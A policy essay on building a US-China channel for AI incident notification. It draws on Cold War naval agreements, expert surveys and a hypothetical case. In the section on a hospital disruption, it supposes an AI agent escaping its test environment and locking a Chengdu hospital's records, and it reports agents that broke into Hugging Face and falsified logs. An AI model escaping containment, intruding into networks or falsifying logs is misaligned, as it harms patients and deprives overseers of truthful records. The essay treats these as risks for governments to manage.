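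The reviews later resumed. In 2016, two years after Russia annexed Crimea, American officers used one in Naples to complain about Russian aircraft flying too close (Stars and Stripes, *Navy chief Russia US affirm safety at sea pact amid increased incidents*, 2016). The U.S. Navy announced another review in 2021, but it is unclear whether the two navies have held any since Russia invaded Ukraine. The agreement did not end the incidents. A Naval Historical Foundation book review mentions more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between American forces and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies.

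### Why the Chinese copy did worse

Washington and Beijing have already tried this model. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the 1998 maritime agreement between their defence ministries took many of its provisions from the 1972 US-Soviet agreement. The two sides take turns hosting annual consultations and keep the details private. Beijing cancelled the talks after Nancy Pelosi's two-day visit to Taiwan, and the April 2024 meeting was the first since December 2021 (The Washington Times, 2024). The US-Soviet talks had almost the same design but continued through the Soviet war in Afghanistan.

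The most likely explanation is that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to sail freely around the world, while China objects to American surveillance near its coast. The National Defense University judges that China harasses American ships to make those missions riskier and so change American behaviour. An agreement that made every encounter safe would remove that pressure. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* also argues that the two countries' readings of the law of the sea cannot be reconciled.

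AI accidents look more like the Soviet case in this respect, since neither government gains if a runaway agent breaks into the other's hospitals. But a navy owns its ships, while private companies build most advanced AI systems, so the official in the talks may know less about an incident than an engineer who is not there. A collision leaves visible damage on both ships, but an intrusion by an AI agent may leave only computer logs, some of them held by a company reluctant to share them. American and Soviet ships also met constantly, which gave the annual reviews plenty to discuss.

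AI definitions would also go out of date faster. Shugart points out in *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) that when a Russian fighter struck an American Predator drone over the Black Sea in 2023, its conduct would have broken the 1972 agreement if the Predator had carried a crew. A similar gap in an AI agreement might become embarrassing within a year or two, rather than half a century.

### Six design choices

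The usual advice is to keep the agenda narrow. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a study of missile launch notifications, finds that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries have lasted, while broad and intrusive ones often fail because the parties lack shared security interests. Modest agreements may last partly because they require so little that countries have little reason to break them. The main objection to a narrow agenda is that Beijing has usually wanted a broad one. According to Sputnik, a foreign reporter suggested at a press briefing on 28 September that the new mechanism, with its focus on safety and warnings, reflected American thinking more than Chinese. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not dispute this and repeated Beijing's call for the United Nations to take the lead. If Washington insists on a narrow agenda, it may need to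 discuss some of Beijing's subjects elsewhere.

Holding separate meetings on chips would keep the AI sessions free of a dispute that nobody in the room can settle. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested this in May, telling AFP that it "may help create a better atmosphere" (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept export controls out of their September proposal for incident alerts. But separate meetings do little if the same people attend both. *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent had pushed for months for tougher action on chips and got the new rule hours before he left for Shenzhen. According to the same article, he was due to discuss AI safety there with He Lifeng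 and also planned to raise the Nvidia spying case. It would be better to give the AI sessions their own leaders, who could truthfully say that they were not responsible for chips. Beijing might lose interest, though, in talks where it cannot raise the subject it cares about most.

Technical agencies have staff who can tell a serious incident from a trivial one. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, call for talks between government technical experts, who could compare ways of testing whether an AI model will help someone make a biological weapon. These experts would have little authority over other ministries, as the health agencies' experience in 2020 showed, and would struggle to discuss a test without revealing what their own country's models can do. Melanson's remark about the Soviet Navy suggests another way to choose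 agencies, by picking those that would gain standing at home from the contact and so would argue for keeping it.

**Fixed meeting dates** would make it harder for the dialogue to lapse through neglect, as it did after 2024. Cifrino's argument in 1980 worked because the agreement required a review every year. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes a related case for a "habit of talking" before an emergency. The AI dialogue does not have that habit yet. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported in November that the two sides had confirmed 27 November for their next session, but there is no confirmed account of the session. A fixed date also gives an angry government a meeting to cancel. Beijing cancelled the maritime talks although they were supposed to be annual.

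**Low publicity** makes a meeting less useful for public protest. It worked for the naval staffs in 1971 and 1972, when their task was to write rules. An AI channel needs more publicity because companies and hospitals have to know whom to call. Secrecy would also make American legislators suspicious of any contact with China on advanced technology. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the rules and contact points, confirm that each meeting took place, and keep discussion of particular incidents private. Even this offers limited protection, since Beijing cancelled maritime talks whose details were confidential.

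**Notification duties agreed in advance** are the most promising of the six. They let an official who wants to warn the other side cite a rule instead of having to win an argument at home first, and staying silent would break that rule. Russia kept sending missile launch notices after it suspended New START, partly because a separate agreement covered them. However, an AI duty would be harder to police than a missile one. The United States can see a missile launch from space even if nobody announces it, but a government could hide an AI accident on its own territory for years.

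### What former officials think is feasible

Kimmel's 2026 survey of seven former US officials and six Track II or AI safety participants also helps show which subjects to start with. Respondents gave each of the twelve topics two ratings from 1 to 5, one for feasibility, meaning the chance that a government dialogue would make meaningful progress on it, and one for its value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

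On feasibility alone, the former officials put only nuclear risk and open-source software security above 50 per cent. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, four subjects came out ahead:

- models that help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks from non-state actors;
- nuclear risk.

Kimmel recommends starting with the weapons threats, because officials can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests broadly match. But people who had negotiated with China gave three of the four leading subjects no better than even odds. Those three rank high because of their high value and the Track II group's optimism. A government that mainly wanted an early success would choose nuclear risk or software security instead.

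The sample is too small to support fine distinctions. If one of the seven officials had changed a rating by two points, the group's average would have moved by almost 0.3, which could easily put a topic on the other side of the scale's midpoint. Kimmel also relied mostly on his own contacts, and the negotiators among them were all American, so the survey cannot show what Chinese officials consider feasible. The survey came before the September summit.

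For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues collected 30 Chinese and 14 American texts in April 2024, including laws, standards, company white papers and technical reports on models. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or form of governance discussed, and two of the researchers independently judged how far the two countries overlapped on each topic.

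They found strong overlap on the need for AI systems to be reliable and for users to know how they work. Overlap was only moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity and model testing. For instance, one Chinese evaluation classed dangerous chemicals as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography, while American documents dealt with whether a model would make it easier to build a weapon. Overlap was weak on requiring developers to disclose information, which an incident channel needs, and on controlling inputs such as computing power, which is the subject of the chip dispute.

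The study suggests a different forum for each group of subjects:

| Forum | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Official talks | Testing models for abilities that affect national security; keeping advanced models from non-state actors |
| Technical standards bodies | Reliability, robustness and adversarial testing of commercial products |
| Industry groups | Labelling and tracing AI-generated content |
| Track II | Computing thresholds, registering models, using AI to make AI safer |

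Its subjects for official talks closely match Kimmel's leading group of topics, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Kimmel took some of his twelve topics from this study. The American evidence also relied heavily on Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which Donald Trump has since revoked. Two governments can use similar words in their domestic rules and still refuse to discuss the subject with each other. Siddiqui and colleagues themselves warn that common ground does not show where dialogue would be most valuable.

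### If an agent disrupted a hospital

Suppose an American company is testing an autonomous agent, and the agent escapes its test environment and enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu. It locks the patient records, and doctors have to postpone operations.

The hospital's staff would probably notice the cyberattack first, but they would have no way of knowing that software had acted without human orders. The company could know that if it was watching its agent closely and the records were intact, but neither is certain. The agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs, according to VOA.

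Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give the operators of important networks between one and four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident, so Beijing might hear from the hospital the same morning. American rules are much looser. California's law on frontier AI, as enacted in 2025, gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law counts a loss of control as critical if it causes death or bodily injury, so an attack that only delayed operations might not qualify. Beijing could therefore know of the attack, and suspect the American government, up to two weeks before any American official learned the cause. To close this gap, Paul Triolo advises that each country first require its own major AI companies to report serious incidents.

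The two governments would then need to agree on when to notify each other, and experts have suggested different thresholds. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Under that threshold, Washington would have to warn Beijing as soon as the agent entered the hospital's network. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as the accidental shutdown of a hospital. Under Chan's threshold, Washington would not have to warn Beijing until the records locked. The lower threshold gives the hospital time to disconnect its machines, but it could also produce so many alerts that recipients stopped paying attention. One solution would be to require a short notice when an agent enters a sensitive network, such as a hospital's or a power company's,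 and a full report if it does damage.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides incidents into accidents during research and deliberate attacks that use AI. In the first hours, nobody in Beijing could tell which had happened in Chengdu. An American message would have to give details that an attacker would be unlikely to volunteer, such as when the agent escaped, which addresses it was using and how to block it. The company might resist for fear of lawsuits, and American security officials might because the details would reveal what the agent could do. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect such information.

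Someone also has to be on duty to receive the message. When it is 2 p.m. in Washington in winter, it is 3 a.m. in Beijing, so the dedicated technical staff whom Triolo expects to run the channel would need a night shift. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of mid-November, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The duty officer in Beijing would need standing permission to acknowledge the alert and pass it to the hospital without waiting for superiors. Otherwise, the channel could stay silent, as the defence link did during the balloon incident of 2023.

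The presidents do not need to hear about every case. Sisson says the leaders should be contacted quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. An incident at one hospital probably falls below that level, so the technical staff could handle it and inform Bessent and He the same day. The case should go to Trump and Xi if the agent spread to the electricity grid, if patients died, or if Beijing was about to publicly accuse Washington of an attack. By then the two leaders would need an agreed account of the facts, which only the technical staff could give them.

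### Objections in Washington and Beijing

American hawks argue that Beijing gains even from talks that produce nothing. In Kimmel's account of their case, long negotiations delay changes that China does not want, let it look like a responsible power and put off binding rules. This is a good argument against holding back an export control or a sanction to keep a dialogue alive. It is a much weaker argument against incident notices, which do not require Washington to delay anything.

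The hawks add that Beijing means something different by "safety", and that it has been slow to honour earlier promises on hacking and trade. Both complaints are fair. But negotiators can avoid the first problem by describing events, such as an AI agent entering a hospital's network, instead of using the word "safety". The 2015 pledge on hacking depended on what a government knew and intended, which outsiders could hardly judge. A promise to report accidents that reach the other country is easier to check, because that country will often discover the accident anyway and will know whether it was warned. A government could still conceal accidents that stayed within its borders.

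China objects that Washington uses talk of safety to hold it back. Kimmel cites a Chinese state media article that accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. American behaviour gives this some support. After the Shenzhen summit, according to The Straits Times, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. His government had tightened the chip rules days earlier. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether an American offer to compare safety tests was also a way to collect evidence against Chinese models.

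Trump has the same suspicion about China. In September he said of the Chinese, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading", CBS News reported. Both fears concern limits on developing AI, such as a pause in training, and such limits would hurt one side more than the other. A duty to report accidents would apply equally to both. At first it might burden Washington more, since the escaped agents that have become publicly known in 2026 were built with American models. An agreement to report incidents is therefore a better place to begin than a shared limit, though it would do little about the dangers that worry advocates of a pause.

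Guo's comments in September show that Beijing is far from treating the AI dialogue as a separate technical matter. According to Xinhua, he described the dialogue as part of building a stable US-China relationship based on respect, fairness and equality. If Beijing later decides that Washington is not showing enough respect, it can use the same reasoning to stop the dialogue.

### What unofficial experts can do

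Track II dialogues are the easiest talks to keep going in a crisis, because neither government has to explain why it allowed them. In July 2026 American and Chinese specialists met at a nuclear security training centre near Beijing that their governments had built together, although official channels on nuclear security were closed. They agreed that humans must stay involved whenever nuclear facilities use AI, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *When Official Channels Close, Track IIs Keep Diplomacy Moving*. The Initiative helps organise the dialogue, so it has an interest in praising it. The Initiative's Chinese partners include the state body that runs the centre, so Beijing could presumably end these meetings too.

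Unofficial dialogues mainly supply ideas and help prepare for official talks. R. David Edelman, who has taken part in a dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University for seven years, says that serving officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" and 50-page studies, and that unofficial experts can test a proposal while both governments keep "total deniability" (Hass and Edelman, 2026, in *From Geneva*). These experts could, for example, work through the Chengdu case and draft a one-page alert form for officials to amend. The dialogues can also bring in knowledge that governments lack, because many of the people who understand advanced models work for companies and universities.

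Good preparation by experts does not guarantee a good official meeting, because only officials can agree on its agenda and goals. MacCarthy and Schonander credit the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue with laying some of the groundwork for the Geneva talks of May 2024. Ryan Hass, Edelman's colleague in the same dialogue, calls those talks "shambolic" because diplomats had not agreed on an agenda or goals beforehand.

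Unofficial experts can also agree on more than their governments will accept. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes a 2023 statement in which scientists from both countries and elsewhere called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Neither government has required this. Unofficial experts also cannot order a company to report an accident, see classified evidence about who attacked a hospital, or assure Beijing on Washington's behalf that the attack was a mistake.
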